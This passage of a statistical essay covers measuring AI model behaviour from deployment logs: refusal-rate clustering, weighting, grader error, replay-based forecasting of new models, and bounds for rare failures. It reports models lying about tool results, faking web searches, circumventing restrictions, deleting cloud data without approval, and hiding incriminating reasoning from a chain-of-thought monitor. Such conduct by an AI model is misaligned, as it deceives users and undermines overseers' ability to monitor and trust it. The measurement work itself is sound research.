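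Uneven use also makes the average per message less precise. If the ten people are a sample of a wider group and their rates vary independently, the effective number of users is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_u n_u\right)^2}{\sum_u n_u^2} \approx 3.3.$$

Kireyev's study shows how much this can widen an error bar. He tested whether a refusal makes a user less likely to send another message. A model sometimes refuses one request and answers a nearly identical one, so he compared what users did next in the two cases. The table gives three of his results for riskier WildChat prompts, in percentage points.

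| Model | Conversations | Users | Effect of a refusal | 95% interval, conversations treated as independent | 95% interval, clustered by user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29,936 | 10,130 | +8.2 | 6.0 to 10.3 | −5.9 to 22.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 36,410 | 4,483 | −13.4 | −14.6 to −12.2 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| GPT-4o | 14,966 | 10,399 | −2.9 | −4.1 to −1.7 | −4.4 to −1.5 |

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, clustering by user made the standard error 6.55 times larger, the biggest increase in the study. This raised the variance about 43-fold, so the 29,936 conversations gave an estimate only as precise as about 700 independent ones would. After clustering, the seemingly strong evidence that refusals encourage people to continue was no longer statistically significant.

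Users in this sample had three conversations each on average. If every user had had exactly three, Kish's design effect would have been at most 3, even with perfect correlation within each user. A factor of 43 means that a few users strongly influenced the result. Some of them kept trying to get an answer after a refusal. Of the messages that followed a refusal, 41% were empty, which made the model try again. When Kireyev compared refused conversations only with conversations by other users, the estimated effect fell to 1.9 points.

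Clustering by user made little difference for GPT-4o, where most conversations came from people who appeared only once. It also requires user identifiers, which some logs lack. LMSYS-Chat-1M, another widely used public collection, has none, so Kireyev could group its conversations only by similar prompts.

### Weighting and its limits

An analyst who knows each interaction's chance of reaching the log can correct for uneven selection. The method is inverse-probability weighting, which the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson set out in 1952. If the frame contains $N$ interactions, the estimated rate is

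$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{log}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

An interaction with a one-in-ten chance of being logged counts ten times, once for itself and nine times for similar interactions that were not logged.

Suppose a safety filter flags 10,000 of a million conversations. Reviewers read all of these and find a certain misbehaviour in 3,000. They also read 2,000 of the 990,000 unflagged conversations, chosen at random, and find it in four. The misbehaviour appears in 25% of the conversations they read. But each unflagged conversation had a 1-in-495 chance of selection, so the weighted estimate is

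$$\frac{3{,}000 + 4 \times 495}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.50\%.$$

Its standard error is about 0.1 percentage points, almost all of it from the four unflagged cases, each of which stands for 495 conversations.

Hicke and Tomlinson used the same idea to check the language model that labelled whether tasks were completed. They read equal numbers of WildChat conversations that it had marked completed, partly completed and not completed. Their labels agreed with the model's only 52% and 39% of the time. After they reweighted the sample to match each label's frequency in the whole dataset, the estimated agreement rose to 72% and 81%.

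Weighting works only if every relevant interaction has some chance of reaching the log. If the reviewers had read only flagged conversations, they would have counted 3,000 cases and missed about 2,000 more. Weighting could not recover the missed cases, because no conversation in the log would represent them.

Very small chances also cause trouble, and Kireyev had a related problem in his study. His method requires every prompt to have some chance of a refusal and some chance of an answer. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the riskier prompts, and the estimated chance of refusal was above 90% for nearly half of them. So few comparable prompts received an answer that the interval was 23 points wide, and he excluded the model from his main results.

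When a known share $s$ of the traffic cannot be logged, the analyst can still bound the overall rate of a behaviour. If the rate in the rest of the traffic is $r$, the overall rate must lie between $(1-s)\,r$ and $(1-s)\,r + s$. For example, if the refusal rate in the log is 12% and 20% of traffic is missing, the overall refusal rate is between 9.6% and 29.6%. The analyst can narrow this range only with evidence or assumptions about the missing traffic.

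An analyst rarely knows each conversation's chance of being logged, so she has to weight by observable features such as subject or length. This is valid if the behaviour is equally common in logged and unlogged conversations that share those features. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, give a reason to doubt that simple features are enough. They trained classifiers to identify which of seven collections a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. The classifiers were right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing.

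The researchers then selected conversations so that each pair of collections had the same mix of subjects, tasks, follow-up patterns and lengths. If those features had accounted for the differences between collections, the classifiers' accuracy would have fallen to about 50%. It fell only from 78.7% to 74.9% for WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and stayed above 77% for the other two pairs.

The remaining differences affect a refusal rate only if they are related to refusal. The experiment did not test this, so matching on subject and length may leave an unmeasured bias. Matching on the classifier's score worked better in one respect, since it removed much of the difference in subjects and tasks without using subject or task labels. An analyst could use such a score to construct weights, but would first need a sample of messages from the population she wants to describe.

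### Several configurations under one name

A log labelled with one model's name can contain several versions of it. Kireyev estimated that the March 2023 version of GPT-4 refused 11% of WildChat's riskiest prompts, the November 2023 version 42%, and the January 2024 version 26%. If all three were logged as "GPT-4", the overall refusal rate would depend largely on how much of the traffic came from each version.

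The system prompt, the sampling temperature and any filters around the model can differ as well. Some products choose between models automatically. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a router in ChatGPT sent some requests to a fast model and others to a slower reasoning model. Comparing the two models' refusal rates in a log would be misleading if the router sent them different kinds of request.

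Faults can also create unintended configurations. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, September 2025) describes three faults in Anthropic's serving systems that had degraded some of Claude's answers over the previous weeks. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the third could make the software discard the most likely next token. The faults did not come from new weights, so a log sorted by model version would not have separated the affected answers from the others.

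The overall rate in such a log is a weighted average, $\sum_c w_c\,p_c$, where $w_c$ is the share of traffic in configuration $c$ and $p_c$ is the rate in that configuration. The routing fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. If a model refused 12% of correctly routed requests and 30% of misrouted ones, the overall rate would be 12.1% at the smaller share and 14.9% at the larger. Anthropic also found that once a user's request reached the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. The faulty answers were therefore concentrated among certain users, which is another reason to cluster by user.

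Even a dated version name may not identify a fixed system. In WildChat, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo refused 8.4% of riskier prompts that month and 25.4% in March 2024, at the same sampling temperature. Kireyev attributes the rise to changes in the prompts' content and risk, but the dataset would not show an unannounced change on OpenAI's servers.

In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) study an AI agent that conducts job interviews. The company made three significant updates to the agent between March and August 2026. It used models with fixed version names, though the supplier could still change what it served under those names. The agent's measured reliability also changed between updates. At the estimated rate of change, after about five weeks the uncertainty in a forecast based on one evaluation would be as large as the biggest change seen at any update.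 This figure is imprecise because it is based on only a few sudden changes.

Operators can avoid part of the problem by recording the exact version, system prompt, temperature and server route with each interaction. An analyst could then calculate how often a behaviour occurs under each configuration and weight those rates by how much each configuration is expected to be used in future. If the log gives only the month, she can check whether the rate jumps when a known change was made.

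### Correcting for grader error

Most logs are too large for people to read, so analysts use another language model to label each conversation. Its mistakes matter most when the behaviour is rare. Let $p$ be the true prevalence, $s$ the grader's sensitivity (the share of real cases it flags) and $f$ its false-positive rate (the share of other conversations it flags). The observed rate is

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

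Suppose the grader flags 0.5% of conversations, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.4%. The corrected prevalence is

$$p = \frac{0.005 - 0.004}{0.9 - 0.004} \approx 0.11\%.$$

In a log of 10,000 conversations, the grader would flag 50. About 10 of these would be real cases and 40 would be mistakes. The grader would miss one other real case.

The corrected prevalence is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. It would be 0.22% if that rate were 0.3%, and zero if the rate were 0.5%. Testing the grader on 2,000 conversations known to be free of the behaviour would give a standard error of 0.14 percentage points for the false-positive rate, which is larger than the corrected prevalence. Reducing this error to 0.02 points would take about 100,000 such conversations.

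Having people read the flagged conversations is usually more efficient. If they confirm ten of the 50, the detected prevalence is 0.10%, and dividing by the sensitivity of 90% gives 0.11% again. Random variation in the number of confirmed cases contributes a standard error of only about 0.035 percentage points. The analyst still needs a reliable estimate of sensitivity, which requires finding real cases that the grader missed.

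Both methods assume that the grader makes errors at the same rate in the log as in the test set. Hicke and Tomlinson found that their grader often marked a conversation as incomplete when the user had no definite task and had only written "Hi". Active users may state their tasks more clearly, so the grader may have exaggerated the difference in success between casual and active users.

Two graders can also disagree about what counts as the behaviour. Kireyev's main grader and a second one agreed on 89% of first answers overall. But for GPT-4o mini on riskier prompts in general traffic, the main grader found 978 refusals in 7,348 conversations (13.3%), while the second found 339 (4.6%). Kireyev suggests this model often gives soft refusals, such as declining part of a request but offering something else. The analyst therefore has to decide which standard fits her question before she can correct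 for error.

Human graders also differ in strictness. Two reviewers of the job-interview agent were 0.79 standard deviations apart on the same batches of interviews. When the stricter reviewer joined partway through, the raw scores levelled off, although the agent was improving. Zhang and Esposito could correct for this because the two reviewers had scored many of the same batches. In the corrected scores, the agent's reliability rose by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August. If one reviewer had replaced the other with no overlap, Zhang and Esposito could not have told from the ratings alone whether a change in scores came from the agent or the grader.

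## Predicting a new model's rates from an old model's conversations

A developer about to replace a model has many conversations with the old model but none between real users and the new one. The old model's failures may be a poor guide to the new model's, since Chang and colleagues found that a new pre-training run changes which prompts a model fails on. Deployment simulation avoids this problem by giving logged prefixes to the new model and measuring its responses, so the developer tests the exact weights that users will get. The developer still does not know whether the old conversations resemble those the new model will have, or whether the replay reproduces the conditions of the live product.

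### Replaying a deployment

Williams and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, describe five steps:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the deployed model. Keep the prefix that ends with each message and discard the rest of the conversation.
2. Have the candidate model write the next response.
3. Run an automated audit of the new responses to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
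4. Fix a grading prompt for each behaviour and count how often the grader flags a response. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare the rates.

Sampling by message gives more weight to long conversations and heavy users. GPT-5 Thinking graded only the last response in each conversation. Using the same grader before and after release makes the two rates comparable, but an accurate forecast then predicts the grader's labels, including the wrong ones.

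In the notation $X \to Y$, model $X$ writes the responses and the prefixes come from model $Y$'s deployment. For a behaviour $c$, $r_c(X \to Y)$ is its prevalence in the replay, and $r_c(X)$ is its prevalence when $X$ is in real use. The method uses $r_c(X \to Y)$ to estimate $r_c(X)$. For example, to forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour, the team ran 5.4→5.2, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages that people had sent to GPT-5.2.

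They tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and nine were mostly forms of misalignment, such as lying about what a tool returned. Of the 1.3 million conversations, about 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered new ones on 20 April. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

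### Rises and falls

When a behaviour's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. The team compared simulation with Challenging Prompts, an OpenAI test built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The test covers only nine of the disallowed-content behaviours. On the 13 large changes that both methods could be tested on, simulation was right 12 times (92%) and Challenging Prompts 7 times (54%).

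The gap between simulation and Challenging Prompts comes from only a few cases. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concern extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the test, so it predicted no change and the team scored it as wrong. The simulated rates for extremism were only about one or two per 100,000 responses, so luck may have helped simulation there. Without extremism, simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. Counting changes of every size, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

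Simulation also gives a rate directly. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, calculated by dividing the larger of the forecast and observed rates by the smaller. With that error, a forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be 15 or 6.67 per 100,000. Across 60 combinations of behaviour and release, the logarithms of the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91.

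That correlation is easy to achieve because GPT-5.4's observed rates range from about 2 to 322 per 100,000. Any forecast will correlate well if it reflects that fabricated facts are common and extremism is rare. Calculated from the published GPT-5.4 rates, the correlation is 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's production rates.

### The forecast of no change

Reusing the previous model's rates requires no simulation. The team had predicted that simulation would beat this baseline overall, but the results for GPT-5.4 did not support this. Simulation was better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse ($p = 0.66$).

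The score was the negative log-likelihood. If the grader flags $K$ of $N$ responses and the forecast rate is $p$, the score is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\big[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\big],$$

and lower is better. Common behaviours and severe underestimates have the most influence on the average. The table gives some of the results per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast by simulation | GPT-5.4, observed | Better forecast |
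|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | No change |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Simulation |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | No change |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | Simulation |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | No change |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | Simulation |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team found that auditing a simulated deployment of that model would have revealed it before release. But the simulation-based forecast of its rate in GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. The forecast was well below GPT-5.2's rate, while the actual rate had tripled.

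Simulation did worse than assuming no change on fabricated facts and better on lying about tools, and these differences nearly cancel in the overall score. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. Because the overall result depends so heavily on these three behaviours, the test doesn't establish that simulation is worse than assuming no change.

Simulation did better where rates changed more. It beat the baseline for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Large changes matter most to a release decision, but a developer can't identify them beforehand. Selecting them afterwards also biases the comparison against the baseline, because its error on each behaviour is exactly the size of the change.

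The registration history is another reason for caution, because the team corrected errors after seeing the outcomes and therefore does not call the final result confirmatory. The April forecasts initially had a small, non-significant lead over the no-change baseline, but a copying error had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting it put the baseline ahead. Simulation gave a better rate than Challenging Prompts for 6 of 9 behaviours. The $p$-value for that comparison was 0.13 with the forecasts made before release, 0.006 with the April forecasts, and 0.047 after the team corrected a mistake that had weakened the baseline.

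### Old conversations or an unrealistic replay

A forecast can be wrong because users' conversations have changed or because the replay differs from the live product. To separate these causes, the team also ran 5.4→5.4, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own deployment. Leaving out the subscript for the behaviour, the error then splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \log\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} + \log\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

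The first term on the right is the prefix error, which compares two replays that use the same model and software but different conversations. The second is the environment error, which compares a replay of GPT-5.4's own traffic with what GPT-5.4 did in deployment. The two errors can cancel. If using the old conversations doubles a rate and the replay software halves it, the forecast will be right by accident.

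Environment error caused most of the worst misses. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The prediction for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. Even on GPT-5.4's own conversations, the replay would have produced calculator hacking at most about 4 times per 100,000 responses, compared with 35.2 in production.

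The team suspects the main cause was generating the replayed responses with different software from the live product's, which they have since changed. If they are right, better engineering could remove much of the error. However, they measured the prefix error inside the faulty environment. If a replay almost never produces a behaviour, comparing two replays provides little evidence of how much a change in conversations would matter in the live product.

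OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median environment error of only 1.2 for a replay of GPT-5.5 on its own traffic. That figure covers disallowed content, but the least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, a form of misalignment. The figure therefore does not prove that the improved software would have forecast calculator hacking correctly.

In the system card, OpenAI forecast the behaviour of the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by having both Sol and GPT-5.5 answer prefixes from GPT-5.5's deployment and comparing the two replays. The relative change between the models is still correct if the replay environment halves both their rates, but not if it suppresses a behaviour in only one of them.

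OpenAI predicted from the replays that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses and that disallowed responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. No other predicted change was statistically significant, even at a lenient 10% level with no correction for testing several behaviours. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because, in improving the software, it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

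### Drift within a deployment

Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates during the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 to measure how much rates drift while the model stays the same. For the median behaviour, this drift was larger than the change from one deployment to the next. Among the quarter of behaviours that varied most, the change between deployments was larger, so replacing the model still caused the biggest shifts.

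Some of the drift may come from OpenAI's changes to its system prompts rather than from users, and some is probably chance. If the 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations were spread evenly over the roughly seven weeks of sampling, each week had about 27,000. A behaviour with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would then appear once or twice in a typical week, and a move from one case to three by chance would look like a threefold rise in the rate.

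Despite these problems, the result is a reason for caution when using last month's log to predict next month's rate. Even if the model stays the same, the rate may change at least as much as it would with a typical new release.

Prefixes sampled from a long window cover more kinds of use and are less sensitive to seasons, while recent prefixes should be closer to the traffic that the new model will receive. The team used long windows and later concluded that recent data might have been better. Their sample of GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January, nearly six weeks before they began measuring GPT-5.4's traffic on 12 March.

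### The turns that the old model wrote

A replay replaces only one response. The old model wrote all the earlier ones, and the conversation might have gone differently if the new model had written them.

In an invented example, role play makes up 5% of the old model's prefixes, but it will make up 20% of the prefixes in the new model's deployment because the new model encourages it. The new model misbehaves in 1% of its responses during role play and 0.01% of its other responses. Replaying the old model's prefixes would therefore give a forecast misbehaviour rate of about 0.06%, while the real rate would be about 0.21%.

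More generally, let $D_Y(h)$ be the share of the old deployment's prefixes that are $h$, let $D_X(h)$ be its share in the new deployment, and let $m_X(h)$ be the chance that the new model misbehaves after $h$. With a perfect environment,

$$r(X) - r(X \to Y) = \sum_h \big[D_X(h) - D_Y(h)\big]\,m_X(h).$$

The forecast is wrong only to the extent that the prefixes that become more common lead to the behaviour more or less often than average.

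Statisticians call this kind of problem off-policy evaluation. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the aim is to use data collected under an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform. Williams and colleagues cite a 2013 paper on computational advertising by Léon Bottou and colleagues, which treats a change to a deployed learning system as a counterfactual intervention. Advertising has the same difficulty because a company has click records only for the advertisements its old system displayed.

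A standard solution is to reweight the old data, much as inverse-probability weighting corrects for uneven logging. If $\pi_X(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability that model $X$ gives response $a_t$ after the prefix $h_t$, a logged conversation with $T$ responses receives the weight

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_X(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_Y(a_t \mid h_t)}.$$

One method gives more weight to the logged conversations that the new model would have been more likely than the old one to produce. If users respond the same way to the same conversation whichever model they are talking to, and the old model could have produced everything the new one might, this corrects for differences in how the models steer conversations, without replaying any of them.

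The weights multiply from turn to turn, which can greatly reduce the effective sample size. That size is roughly the number of conversations divided by the average squared weight, which can be much more than 1 even though the weights themselves average 1. If the average squared weight is 1.5 for each turn and the turns are independent, it is about 58 for ten turns, so 10,000 conversations would count as only about 170. Real responses can be hundreds of words long, and two models may give the same text very different probabilities, so the reduction would often be much greater.

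Deployment simulation does not need to reweight the last response because the new model writes it. Leaving the earlier turns unweighted introduces some bias but keeps the sample usable. The prefix error gives a rough idea of the size of this bias. GPT-5.4's own prefixes contain its earlier responses, so the comparison of 5.4→5.2 with 5.4→5.4 includes the effects of steering as well as changes in what users ask. Together, these effects came to a factor of about 2.5 at most.

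Emotional reliance, in which a model encourages unhealthy dependence, could plausibly build up over many turns. GPT-5.4 showed it three times as often as the simulation predicted. Steering may have contributed, but a prefix error of at most a factor of 2.5 cannot explain the whole difference.

In preliminary experiments, the team also simulated several turns, but this did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. Large environment errors could have hidden a modest improvement. A more direct test would calculate the prefix error separately for opening messages and later ones, because an opening message comes before any model response and so cannot have been influenced by the old model.

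The small prefix errors also come from comparing successive models in one series. Conversations could change much more if a new model had new tools or if people started using it for different work. The old model's responses earlier in a conversation may also influence the new model's responses, adding to the error.

### Agents and simulated tools

Coding agents are harder to replay than chatbots because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls. The files and websites the old agent used may have changed since. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the damage the developer is trying to predict.

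Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' replies. They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, and for which the full state of the code was available. The simulator could consult four sources:

- the original agent's conversation, including the replies its tools had given
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
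- a database of tool calls and replies from other conversations
- read-only versions of network services

To test realism, they showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these sources and 49.5% when it had all four. A judge that could not tell them apart would choose it half the time.

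A different judge might still detect clues that this one missed. OpenAI also reports a more relevant check, in which GPT-5.4 repeated tasks from its own internal traffic. The simulated misbehaviour rates matched the real ones roughly to within the error bars.

OpenAI has since used replays to assess newer models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that many of the company's observations about GPT-5.6 Sol came from replays, and that the model circumvented restrictions and took unapproved actions more often than GPT-5.5.

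OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Sol with its successor, Astra, on the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval, in 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's. Astra's rate was 53% lower, with a 95% interval of about 30% to 69% if the flags are independent.

Part of the reduction could be measurement error. The monitor looked for misbehaviour in the models' written reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. If the monitor missed a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's, the real improvement was smaller than the measured one.

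A model may also behave differently if it recognises a replay as a test. This seems to be a minor problem in chat. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, the model labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional tests.

The evidence for coding agents is more mixed. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replayed tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. That traffic came from several other models, so Astra's rate might be higher than theirs in real use too. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Evaluation awareness is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, unless it often went unstated in Astra's reasoning.

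### Replaying public conversations

Williams and colleagues also tested whether outside researchers could replay WildChat instead of a company's recent conversations. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote new final responses for 100,000 WildChat conversations. The forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI traffic. The team also used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, and was right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

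An outside grader would usually not see a model's private reasoning. For the misalignment behaviours, hiding the reasoning raised the average error from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. The correlation between WildChat rates and production rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. The forecasts are accurate enough to separate common failures from very rare ones but too rough to detect a doubling in a failure's rate.

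Predictions from WildChat were least accurate for behaviours involving tools and long tasks. For six of these, including lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the other behaviours. Most WildChat conversations are short, and the sampled ones date from 2023 and 2024, before agents became common. Yet when GPT-5.1 responded to WildChat prefixes, it showed calculator hacking at close to the real rate, even though the behaviour was new to that model. Old prefixes can sometimes reveal a new failure because the new model writes the response.

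Sheahan and Carroll also had 15 models from four companies respond to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used GPT-5.4 to flag responses it judged misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios. For those models, the WildChat and Petri rankings were nearly identical (rank correlation 0.97). The two tests could agree because both measure general quality rather than the serious failures that Petri targets. Sheahan and Carroll had no production rates for other companies' models to check the ranking against.

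All of these comparisons between forecasts and production, including the WildChat study, come from OpenAI. Another group could repeat the replays on public data, but it would need a company's production rates to score its forecasts. A stronger independent test would be for another developer to register forecasts for its own model before release and let outside evaluators measure the outcomes.

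## Behaviours too rare to appear in the log

A behaviour can be absent from a log, and from any replay of it, and still occur in a larger deployment. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that deployment simulation loses resolution when events are rare enough. A count of zero still sets an upper limit on the behaviour's rate, but that limit is often too high to be reassuring.

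### The rule of three

Suppose each of $n$ conversations independently has a probability $p$ of showing the behaviour. The chance that none of them does is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$ when $p$ is small. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$e^{-np} = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, if a behaviour's true rate were above $3/n$, the chance of it never appearing in $n$ independent responses would be less than 5%. This does not mean the rate has a 95% probability of being below $3/n$, because that probability also depends on how plausible each rate was beforehand.

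If a behaviour appeared in none of 1.3 million conversations, the size of OpenAI's replay study, the upper limit on its rate would be 2.3 per million conversations. A service with a billion conversations could then have as many as 2,300 cases.

A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only a 9.5% chance of appearing in a million of them, since $1-(1-10^{-7})^{10^6} = 0.095$. In a billion conversations, it would happen about 100 times. A developer who wanted a 95% chance of seeing it at least once would have to check about 30 million conversations.

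When two models' logs both contain no failures, they also cannot show which model fails less often. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned a small open model to write code that compares secret tokens safely. The model fails if it writes an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information about the secret. The original and fine-tuned models typically produce no failures in 2,000 attempts each, which gives both failure rates the same upper limit of 0.15%. The researchers needed a few hundred thousand attempts to show that fine-tuning had helped.

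### Clusters and missed cases

The limit of $3/n$ holds only if the grader catches every case. If it catches only a share $s$ of them, the limit becomes $3/(sn)$, so missing half the cases doubles the limit. For a behaviour that nobody has seen, $s$ is a guess, because there are no real examples to test the grader on.

The limit also assumes that failures are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) works with two unknown quantities: the overall probability of failure and the probability $\lambda$ that one failure directly follows another. Failures then come in runs with an average length of $1/(1-\lambda)$. A log is empty if no run starts, and runs are rarer than failures, so the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about

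$$\frac{3}{n(1-\lambda)}.$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.9, runs average ten failures, and the upper limit on the failure rate for 1.3 million conversations rises from 2.3 to 23 per million. The analyst can't estimate $\lambda$ from a log with no failures, just as she couldn't estimate the correlation between turns from a log with no flattery.

A whole deployment can also act as one cluster, as when material left behind by one agent influenced later agents in AISI's test. If failures depend on an event like this that happens in one month out of twenty, a single month with no logged failures is weak evidence about the long-run rate.

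### Proving reliability by operation

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered flight-control software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. They calculated that, at that failure rate, a tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years.

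Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate a program's failure rate from its history of repairs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the logarithms of these rates kept falling in a straight line, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

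Engineers also could not rely on running several separately written programs together. The combination is extremely reliable if the programs fail independently, but engineers cannot confirm independence by testing at such low failure rates. Language models from separate training runs are unlikely to fail independently, since models trained with the same recipe in the refusal study tended to fail on many of the same prompts.

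Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*: the requirements for the most critical software often lie near or beyond the limit of what anyone can demonstrate. A simple calculation shows how little a clean record proves about a much longer future. If an assessor initially considers every failure probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible, then after $n$ trials without a failure, the chance that the next $m$ are also free of failures is

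$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

After a million clean conversations, the chance that the next million are all clean is about 50%, and the chance that the next billion are all clean is about 0.1%.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the classical argument to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

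Language models accumulate experience much faster, because users send them billions of queries a day. Checking the trials is therefore a bigger obstacle than collecting enough of them, and any failures harm real users while the evidence builds up. The count also restarts with each new model, because *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that test evidence has to come from the same version of the software.

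### Evidence from before the log

An assessor usually has some evidence about a system before it operates. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) responds to the RAND study with conservative Bayesian inference, which uses such evidence without requiring a complete prior distribution. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The method then uses whichever prior distribution compatible with that belief gives the least confidence in the desired claim.

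Suppose the assessor has confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$ and wants to claim that it is at most $b$, a less demanding level. The worst prior puts probability $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $b$, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as possible. After $n$ independent conversations without a failure, the odds in favour of the claim are at least

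$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\,e^{n(b-\varepsilon)}.$$

For 95% confidence, the odds in favour of a claim must reach 19 to 1. The table shows how many conversations without a failure this takes when the claim is at most one failure per million.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10 million | Clean conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 0.8 million |

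The rule of three requires 3 million, so a strong prior belief can greatly reduce the testing needed, though a weak one doesn't reduce it at all. The belief must also set a stricter limit on the rate than the claim does. If the assessor is confident only that the rate is at most $b$ itself, then $\varepsilon = b$, the exponent is zero, and no amount of clean operation raises the guaranteed confidence.

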